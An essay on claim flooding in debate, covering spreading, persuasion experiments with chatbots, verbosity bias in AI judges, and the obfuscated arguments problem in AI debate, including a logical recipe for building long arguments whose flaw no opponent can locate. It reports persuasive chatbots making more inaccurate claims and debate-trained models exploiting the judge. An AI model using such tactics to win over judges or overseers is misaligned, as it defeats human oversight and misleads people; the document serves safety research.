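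School debate went through a similar cycle. In 1979 an executive of Phillips Petroleum, the main sponsor of the National Forensic League, watched a debate at the national championship and could not understand it. According to McCordick, his complaint led the league to create the school version of Lincoln-Douglas, in which students debate values rather than detailed policies. In 2002 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pushed the league to create what became Public Forum, designed so that any reasonably informed person could judge it.

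The new formats kept timed speeches and competitive judging. William McCrady's *Speed in L/D* (2000) explains why speed returned to Lincoln-Douglas. A fast debater could present five or six main arguments instead of the usual three, so the opponent took worse notes and was more likely to drop an argument. McCrady, a coach in Maryland, watched a girl who spoke at more than 200 words a minute defeat one who spoke little more than half as fast and had tried hard to answer everything. Dropping an insignificant argument was not supposed to lose anyone a Lincoln-Douglas round, but judges still had to decide which arguments were significant.

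The founders of Public Forum gave judges even less guidance at first. In 2003, when the event was still called Ted Turner Debate, Durkee noted that its stated purpose of "promoting audience and media centered debate" was little help to a judge choosing a winner. By 2017 McCordick found the event much faster than before, though still the easiest format to understand. In 2020 The 3NR reported that many Public Forum rounds were as fast as policy debates. These last two reports are impressions, not word counts like Southworth's, but they agree that Public Forum got faster.

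### Judges who will not credit a blur

Under the NFA's college rules, debaters can lose a round for speaking too fast. The NFA calls spreading "antithetical" to the event and encourages judges to warn debaters who speed. If a debater ignores the warning, the NFA strongly encourages the judge to give that debater the loss, even if they won on the issues. If both debaters ignore warnings, both can lose, according to the University of Lynchburg's *Competitive tournament events*. Judges who encourage speed can be removed from the national tournament, and their schools then have to pay for the rounds they miss. Unlike a request to speak slowly, these penalties change the incentives. But the rules set no limit in words per minute, and a strict judge may have to vote against the better case.

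Brooks instead wanted judges to credit only evidence they had understood during the speeches, and to read nothing afterwards except to settle a question of ethics. An argument delivered too fast to understand would then count for nothing, even if the other side never answered it. Judges can also refuse to credit undeveloped arguments. In the example above, if an argument must be at least 160 words long to count, the fast team can make only 16 in eight minutes, and the slower team has time to answer each one in 80 words.

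Judges differ in how much they will do this. McCrady describes some who can follow fast speech and expect an equally fast reply. Others can't follow it but give the speaker credit for putting the opponent at a disadvantage, and a third group criticises it. In a comment on McCordick's essay, a judge with eight years' experience pointed out that no rule requires giving every argument equal value. But discretion also causes problems. Brooks's teams received CEDA ballots on which judges rejected an argument simply because it was "an NDT argument", which gave the students no idea what they should have said.

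Debaters can also influence who judges them. According to Southworth, when tournaments let teams rank the judges they prefer, the rankings began to favour judges who read evidence after the debate. Brooks said debaters would choose a first-year graduate student just out of the NDT over someone who wrote one of the best argumentation textbooks. A judge who refuses to credit spreading may therefore judge fewer fast teams.

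A debater facing a fast opponent can save time by grouping arguments, which means giving one answer to several at once. This works best when the arguments overlap. Suppose the negative offers six reasons why a carbon tax would cause a recession, and all six assume that the tax takes full effect immediately. The affirmative can answer them together by pointing out that the plan phases the tax in over ten years. If only five of the six make that assumption, the affirmative has left the sixth unanswered.

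### The case for spreading

Both teams can spread, and both know the rules in advance. Scott Deatherage, the coach at Northwestern University, one of the strongest debating colleges, defended the practice in The Daily Northwestern's *An intellectual game* (2001) as a way "to push kids to think faster." A debater with 30 arguments to answer and time for 15 has to work out which ones could decide the round, then do it again in a shorter rebuttal. This gives debaters practice in choosing what to answer, although a slower debate with strict time limits would provide some of that practice too.

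Tammie Peters defended policy debate in 2003 by arguing that only sustained work on a topic shows students how complicated public problems are. Some evidence suggests that policy debate helps students. Education Next's *Making the Case for Student Debate Leagues* (2024) reports a study of Boston schools in which debaters' gains in English equalled about two-thirds of a year of ninth-grade learning. The study compared debaters with students who did not debate, rather than fast debaters with slow ones, so the benefit may have nothing to do with speed.

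Spreading can amount to claim flooding, but it isn't necessarily a Gish gallop. The arguments may be strong, and debaters normally have to show their opponents the evidence. Both sides also practice answering a flood of arguments before a judge who keeps a record. Spreading becomes hard to distinguish from a Gish gallop when debaters rely on the convention about unanswered arguments to win with ones they know to be poor, such as the argument linking child support to nuclear war. Even then, their opponents have had months to prepare for a single resolution, whereas Gish's opponents often faced objections from outside their field.

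## How the number of claims sways human and AI judges

By convention, policy debate judges give weight to unanswered arguments. Other listeners, who have no such convention, may still take a long list of arguments as a sign of a good case. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in two experiments. They varied how many arguments students read for a proposal, how good the arguments were, and whether the proposal would affect the students.

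Students with little at stake in a proposal agreed with it more after reading nine arguments than after reading three. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, linked this result to a rule of thumb that "length implies strength". People may learn the rule because strong cases often come with longer and more detailed arguments. These students also agreed more when three weak arguments were added to three strong ones. Adding the weak arguments did not increase agreement among students whom the proposal would affect, and quality mattered more to them than number. A later experiment supported the prediction that weak arguments can make strong ones less persuasive to readers who care about the issue.

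According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), Petty and Cacioppo called arguments "strong" in this research if people who thought about them had mostly favourable thoughts. A false claim could therefore count as strong if it sounded plausible. Careful readers may resist a flood of silly arguments but still believe a flood of plausible false ones.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 book, treats the number of arguments as a cue that can persuade people who don't examine the arguments themselves. Such cues matter more when listeners lack the motivation to examine a message, or can't examine it because they are distracted or don't know the subject. Gish's audiences cared a great deal about evolution, but few could have assessed a claim about radiometric dating. Claim flooding makes claims even harder to assess because it leaves less time to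 think about each one.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), Chaiken gave students either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Six arguments were more persuasive than two for students who expected to discuss the topic later, but the number made no difference to the other students, who may have relied on the communicator's likeability instead. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three. The researchers made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on the questions in their own final exam. Overall, nine arguments were not significantly more persuasive than three.

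### Chatbots that argue with facts

Chatbots have since let researchers study far larger numbers of claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, and rated the statements again. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and the stances covered 707 issues, including healthcare, immigration and taxation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

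The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and others told it to use stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or listen before arguing. The most effective was the information prompt, which told it to present a lot of facts and evidence. This prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values and listening first both did worse than the basic prompt.

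The researchers had GPT-4o list every fact-checkable claim in the chatbots' messages. It found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations, or roughly five in each. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages, and their results correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check did not cover the later models that made the most claims.

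Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95 per cent interval was very wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, described AI as effective at persuasion, "although not extraordinarily" so.

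Overall, 81 per cent of the claims counted as accurate, but the share fell when the most persuasive models used the information prompt:

| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and fewer than ten otherwise. At these rates, inaccurate claims rose from about two per conversation to nine or ten, while accurate claims at least doubled. An opponent would have had to find the nine or ten inaccurate claims among more than 25 before refuting them.

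The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A large Llama model told to make up information made slightly more inaccurate claims than it did with the ordinary information prompt, but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable additional effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The chatbots may have made false claims because they ran out of accurate ones.

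### What the researchers randomised

The experiments assigned chatbot prompts to participants at random, so the larger changes of opinion under the information prompt were caused by that prompt. It also caused the chatbots to make more claims, and the best persuaders to make less accurate ones. But the experiments did not randomise the number of claims. A chatbot told to use evidence may also choose more relevant points or sound more knowledgeable, so the figure of 0.30 points per claim is a correlation across prompts.

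Another part of the study suggests that the number of claims only partly explains persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade a participant most. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. For the open-source chatbots, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points, so most of the improvement probably came from something else. In a separate analysis of all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75 per cent among models that had their developers' own training.

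### Fewer words, fewer claims

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to randomising quantity. It compared chatbots with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged about 54 words. The chatbots wrote 294 words in under a second and moved opinion 4.6 points further in a pooled comparison. Forty-three of the debaters then practised for about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, which reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

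The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive. The restriction was assigned at random, so it caused the loss, but it changed message length, speed and the number of claims together, and any of them could have been responsible. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by much less. This suggests that the AI became less persuasive more because it gave less information than because it seemed less warm.

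The comparison with the coached debaters is evidence that persuasion doesn't depend only on the number of claims. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a new total of between four and five. The restricted AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Even so, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

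Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little persuasion, a long list might look like a strong case, or more claims might give each listener a better chance of hearing an argument that appeals to them. The last could have a large effect. If each claim independently had a 5 per cent chance of appealing to a listener, the chance that at least one would do so is 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. A judge would find it harder to ignore an argument that seemed convincing than to ignore the length of a list.

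Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to protect a debate's verdict, because the judge votes at the end, before the effect has had time to fade.

### When more claims made no difference

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used the information prompt with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The 1,500 British participants discussed 60 issues on which the 2025 chatbots had been relatively persuasive. Among the third who saw no label or warning, average support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points. Across all conversations, 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims counted as accurate under the same fact-checking procedure. A chatbot can therefore use many facts to persuade without the loss of accuracy found in 2025.

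They also report 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 in the earlier study, and suggest the newer model is the most obvious reason. But the earlier figure is an average across all eight prompts and 19 models. With the information prompt, GPT-4o made 25 claims, or about 3.5 per message in an average conversation of seven turns. The newer model may therefore have made fewer claims per message than GPT-4o did with the same prompt.

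Before the conversation, some participants saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would defend and the order to hide its purpose. Their support rose by 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 among participants who were told only that they were talking to an AI. The chatbot made about two claims per message in both groups, so a similar density of claims had about half the effect on people who knew the chatbot's purpose. Participants who saw the card also reported more counterarguing. A debate judge already knows that both sides are trying to win, which may offer some of the same protection.

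*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the effect of shortening a chatbot's replies. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it. Without an instruction to be brief, GPT-4 used 1,226 words and made 26.2 claims per conversation, and belief fell by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When told to be as brief as it could while staying persuasive, it used 588 words and made 17.7 claims, and belief fell by 13.8 points. After adjusting for participants' initial beliefs, the shorter replies reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the longer ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

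At 0.30 points per claim, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, which is more than this interval includes. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted claims differently and tried to change different kinds of belief. The experiment also had too few participants to detect a modest difference reliably. The shorter replies kept most of the evidence and mainly cut expressions of sympathy and common ground. In a third version, the chatbot had to argue without evidence, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Participants needed some facts to change their minds, but removing a third of the claims did not detectably weaken the effect. This is encouraging for an honest debater, whose task of answering false claims is similar to the chatbot's.

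None of these chatbots had an opponent. Costello and colleagues presented the conversation as a debate in one condition, but only the participant the chatbot was trying to persuade could object. In the comparison with elite debaters, humans and AI spoke to participants separately and never answered each other. AI debate researchers call this kind of setup, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it, consultancy. The experiments show that messages full of claims can change people's opinions, but not whether the effect would survive a rebuttal or how often a judge would choose the wrong answer to a factual question.

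### Length and AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges to compare answers from different systems, and in AI debate a model can replace the human judge. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. It is related to the "length implies strength" rule, but a longer answer doesn't necessarily contain more claims.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used a "repetitive list" test to measure whether AI judges favor padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. A list of five points became a list of ten with the same content. Of the three models tested as judges, all now obsolete, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases,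 and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

More recent results depend heavily on the test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of answers in which one was either padded with filler or cut short. Gemini and Llama models tended to prefer the longer answer in both cases, as a judge that simply likes length would. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler but still preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. Overall, only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers.

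*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, the question set Zheng and colleagues introduced, every judge's verbosity bias was below 0.011. The paper warns against generalising from this result, because the study used only one set of judge instructions and one way of measuring differences in length.

In November, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reported a much stronger preference. Four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles written by four models, seeing each pair in both orders to control for order effects. Without a control for length, the longer summary won about 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. But a longer summary may also cover more of the article, so some of these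 verdicts may have been right. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was only about 0.25. Earlier research cited in the study found that human evaluators also rated longer summaries more highly.

These tests are a poor guide to how an AI judge would handle claim flooding. Filler and reworded lists add no new claims, so a judge that has learned to penalise them might still treat ten specific but false claims as a more complete answer. An older result from Zheng and colleagues is more relevant. When GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on at least one problem it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution to check against reduced the failures to three, but the judge in an AI debate may be weaker than the debaters and have no such solution.

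### Correcting the score

One correction estimates how much of a system's success comes from length and removes it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In simplified form, if p is the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B, the method fits

log(p / (1 − p)) = q + b·d,

where d is the difference in length, b is the judge's preference for length, and q is A's advantage apart from length. It then sets d to zero and recalculates p. Suppose A wins 74 per cent of the time, so that the left side is about 1.05. If length contributes 0.6 of that, the remaining 0.45 corresponds to a corrected win rate of 61 per cent. The correction made rankings harder to manipulate with long answers, and brought them closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous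 chatbots.

AdapAlpaca, another method described in the same work, compares answers of similar length instead. Its designers argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, correcting for length may also remove credit that thorough answers deserve, including long but necessary rebuttals.

Both methods were designed to rank systems over many questions, where errors on individual answers can average out, but an AI debate needs the right verdict on one question. A correction based on length also misses a debater who fits more claims into the same number of words, as college debaters did when they read shorter quotations. Training that rewards a debater for winning will also push it to exploit any preference the correction leaves in the judge. Google DeepMind dealt with verbosity bias in training by limiting how many words its AI critics could use.

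## Physics debates that produced long arguments with hidden flaws

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had no opponent, so nobody could expose their bad claims. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving tested AI debate with people in every role. Two debaters who understood a question well stood in for advanced AI systems, and someone who understood it much less was the judge. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer with any argument that might work.

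Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

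At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts, but they rushed. The team then found smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. From then on the team repeatedly ran a debate, looked at how the dishonest debater had avoided being caught, and changed the rules. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often each one decides a debate.

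### Evasion, framing and shifting definitions

In the early debates, the dishonest debater could avoid questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The opponent responded by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a new question. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered, and both sides often just repeated the most appealing part of their case. These debates were the closest the team came to claim flooding, although the judge's attention ran out more because of the dodging than because of the number of claims.

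The team responded by splitting each answer into claims and debating only one of them. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total. Each then has another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In the team's illustration, a debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later, they are debating whether there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the judge just has to notice that 7 is the only one.

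These rules leave little room for claim flooding, because a debater can make only a few claims and the result depends on one of them. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying loses. To test the rules under bad conditions, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

In a later version, a debater picked at random chose which claim to examine next. A dishonest debater could then return to the same question repeatedly and keep the debate from reaching a claim simple enough to judge. In *Debate update*, the team's December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano describe fixing this by deducting a small part of a debater's score for each choice. Barnes explained the reasoning on Filan's AI safety podcast (2021). An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can lose points several times and win them back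 on reaching it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

Misleading framing was harder to attack because it didn't require a false claim. The dishonest debater broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made true statements that pointed to the wrong answer within that framing. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate criticising this framing instead of presenting their own. The team therefore had both sides present a case at the same time, then attack each other's. Later they also let either debater dispute, in any round, which answer was better given everything claimed so far. The honest debater could then accept all the claims and still challenge the conclusion.

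Shifting definitions caused more trouble once the rules required short, specific claims. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either one, depending on which step the opponent challenged. The switch was hard to explain in 250 characters, and a judge had trouble following the explanation. A length limit that prevents flooding can therefore protect a vague debater. The team addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment of the original statement.

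The debaters also needed a way to express doubt. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer. The honest debater then scores about 0.02 points less than the dishonest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points more when it is false, and so averages about 0.09 points more.

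### An error that neither debater can find

One tactic still worked after all these changes. Barnes had come across it in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the team's rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, much as a policy debate judge accepts a dropped argument.

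Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises when both debaters know a conclusion is false, but the argument for it is so long that they are unlikely to find a mistake by picking steps at random. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge can't treat that answer as a sign that the argument is bad, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The honest debater then has to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. That may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it's true. Even a debater who does know may have learned it from years of solving similar problems and be unable to prove it to a layperson.

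The post's worked example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two very large primes that are extremely hard to recover. The honest debater uses a test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors. The debater defends the test by arguing that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

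The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims look equally doubtful. At least one must be false, but a debater who could always tell which could find a factor by repeating the question about a thousand times with different values of X. In the prime-counting example used to support AI debate, by contrast, Bob always knew which half was false.

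The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its two steps must be wrong but it is impossible to say which. If both sides keep breaking their arguments into smaller steps, one debater eventually tells the judge that a small claim is correct, while the other says it is very probably correct but might not be. Every such claim in the honest argument is correct, but so are almost all of those in the dishonest argument.

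Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one. They were more worried about physics, where they built obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. In their examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, the wrong answer depended on smaller questions, which depended on still smaller ones. At the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and the only sure way they saw to find it was to read everything.

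The honest arguments they wrote out for comparison were also long. Two of them had about 30 questions and answers each with less than half of the argument written out. In the final claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100 against 96 per cent). A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the physics.

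### How to build one

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw will be. Barnes and Christiano show this with formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be some statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater makes two claims:

A, and A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true).

The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend A with another uncertain statement, B, by claiming B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. After doing the same for the second claim, the debater has four claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the four.

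Each further round doubles the number of possible claims without adding another false one. After 14 rounds there are 16,384 possible claims, but the debater has stated only 28, because each round requires two and the debate follows a single branch. An honest debater who must guess which branch to follow has one chance in 16,384 of reaching the false claim. Here, the gap between the effort needed to make a false argument and the effort needed to refute it is far greater than Brandolini's factor of ten.

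In physics, the method is less exact. The debater looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

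### Ten flaws in 10,000 steps

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, 10 of which are flawed, and any one flaw is enough to defeat it. A random check finds a flaw with probability 10/10,000, or 0.001. The chance that k checks find at least one is

1 − 0.999^k.

The judge's chance of finding a flawed step reaches 50 per cent after about 693 checks and 95 per cent after about 2,995. If the judge never checks the same step twice, it reaches 50 per cent after about 670. If each check required a separate debate and ten minutes of the judge's time, 693 checks would take more than 115 hours.

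Repeatedly splitting the argument in half and debating one half doesn't improve the honest debater's odds of finding a flaw if they have to guess which half to choose. With ten flaws spread evenly, the first three guesses are safe because both halves contain at least one. That leaves about one flaw among 1,250 steps. Getting down to a single step takes about ten more guesses, and each is as likely to lose the flaw as to keep it.

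A judge learns very little from successful checks. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have no flaws or ten. An argument with ten flaws would pass 100 random checks about 90 per cent of the time, so after 100 successful checks the judge should be only 52.5 per cent confident that the argument is sound. Even after 693 successful checks, the judge's confidence should be only 67 per cent.

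A debater with a correct 10,000-step argument faces the same difficulty. For the judge to be 90 per cent sure that every step is right, each step can have at most about a 1 in 95,000 chance of being wrong, if errors are independent. An expert can reasonably be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion without meeting that standard, because experience and specialised concepts often allow a much shorter argument. The debater needs the long argument only because the judge can't follow the short one. Dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments if judges accept long arguments that pass a few checks, but rejecting all such arguments makes honest debaters lose whenever a long argument is the only one the judge could follow.

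### Why more time may not help

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't point to a specific flaw, whereas one facing a flood of claims may lack only the time to answer them. More time to search for the flaw would help, but the search could take hundreds or thousands of checks. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power for that many checks, the debaters could simply write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human judge look for mistakes.

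Limiting the number of claims doesn't help either, since the logical method needs only two per round. Extra rounds can hurt the honest debater, because each new split halves their chance of guessing the right branch. Six random checks almost always catch a lie in a crude flood of falsehoods, but they find a flaw in the 10,000-step argument only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Claim flooding is easy to see because anyone can count the claims and notice that the opponent ran out of time. An obfuscated argument is harder to spot because it can consist of a few calm, relevant statements in each round. Dishonest debaters can also use obfuscated arguments in free-text debates, but there they have easier ways to confuse a judge. The structured rules removed many of those easier ways but still allowed obfuscated arguments.

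### What would solve it

One reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote a passage from the other's and show that nothing supported it. The reply was that this would work, and was close to how people might run AI debate in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write out. In complexity theory terms, it would limit debate to the class MA, roughly the questions whose answers have a proof of manageable length that a fast judge can check with some randomness. That falls well short of the PSPACE result that first made debate look promising.

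Another reader proposed debating whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. This would work only if the honest debater had reasons for suspicion that the judge could understand. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might look suspicious if it avoided a simpler approach based on energy, but that in quantum physics a non-expert would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

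Barnes and Christiano also considered trusting an argument only if it would take many errors to invalidate it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. If a debater says 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or misdescribed, so checking one at random finds a bad one about a quarter of the time. If the debater says only 50 do, a single bad paper could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent may have to check all 50. Later formal protocols build on this difference, but they require the honest debater to have an argument that can survive small errors, and some true conclusions may not have one.

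Christiano suggested checking the intuitions behind an answer instead of spelling out every step, an approach now called imitative generalisation. Barnes explained it to Filan using photographs of dogs. A computer searches for written instructions that help people label the breeds correctly in a set of known examples, and people also judge whether the instructions are plausible. They would reject a rule that any picture with snow shows a husky, even if it fitted all the examples. People then use the instructions to label new photographs. For harder subjects, the instructions would have to hold as much knowledge as a neural network and be as easy to improve, while staying understandable to people. Barnes said in 2021 that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

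### How often it happens

Barnes also told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters could reliably use obfuscated arguments. The researchers had built and examined several, and concluded that people could probably learn to use them well with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically", so a better physicist might have easily spotted an error that a few people at OpenAI could not find.

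Researchers have still treated the problem as serious. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the primary way debate could fail to reproduce the result of checking everything, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as an active research area. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments and that some debates may tend to end in it. All three papers cite the 2020 post, so they are not independent evidence of how common the problem is.

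In a 2025 comment, Barnes praised the technical work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes added that such arguments might rarely arise in practice. The method for building them might not work for every false claim, Barnes wrote, and the honest debaters in the physics tests might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so their failure to find it was not reassuring.

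The first attempt to train language models with the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a one-billion-parameter model as both debaters, with questions about passages several thousand words long. In this protocol one debater, the estimator, gives a probability that each of the other's claims is true. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. A model this small may be unable to build a good obfuscated argument, or to find the flaw in one that a stronger model could refute. A better test would have strong debaters build obfuscated arguments on many questions, then count how often equally strong opponents found the flaws.

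## Protocols in which the judge checks only one disputed claim

The structured rules used in the physics debates left little room for claim flooding because the verdict depended on a single claim. If the rules reduce any argument to one disputed claim, the judge can ignore all the others, however many there are. The honest debater still has to steer the debate to a claim that the judge can recognise as false.

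Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an online discussion. An inventor tells a boss that a box can produce electricity forever, and plugs something in to show that it works. An employee knows that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss knows no physics. Shah would have the employee break the objection into four claims: nothing can create or destroy energy, electricity is a form of energy, the box has no infinite source of energy, and these three facts together mean that the box can't produce electricity forever. The inventor has to say which of the four is wrong. If he disputes several, the debate continues on only one, chosen at random.

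Suppose the inventor disputes the first claim. The employee supports it with further claims, for example that physicists have tested the principle many times and that the confirming results outweigh the others. The inventor again has to say which one he disputes. After a few rounds they should be arguing about something concrete that the boss can check, such as the result of one experiment. If every claim splits into five, there are 625 possible final claims after four rounds, but the boss judges only one. The inventor can't win by adding demonstrations, because the employee can concede that the box produces some electricity without conceding that it will run for ever.

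The boss can reach the right verdict this way without understanding why perpetual motion is impossible. The critic who had posed the problem asked what would happen if nobody could explain to the boss what "energy" meant. Shah replied that, with unlimited time for explanation, he didn't expect the gap between judge and debaters to be that large, and that he would want to keep it small. He also accepted that the method fails if both sides know the box can't work but neither can find the inventor's mistake, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

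### Cross-examination

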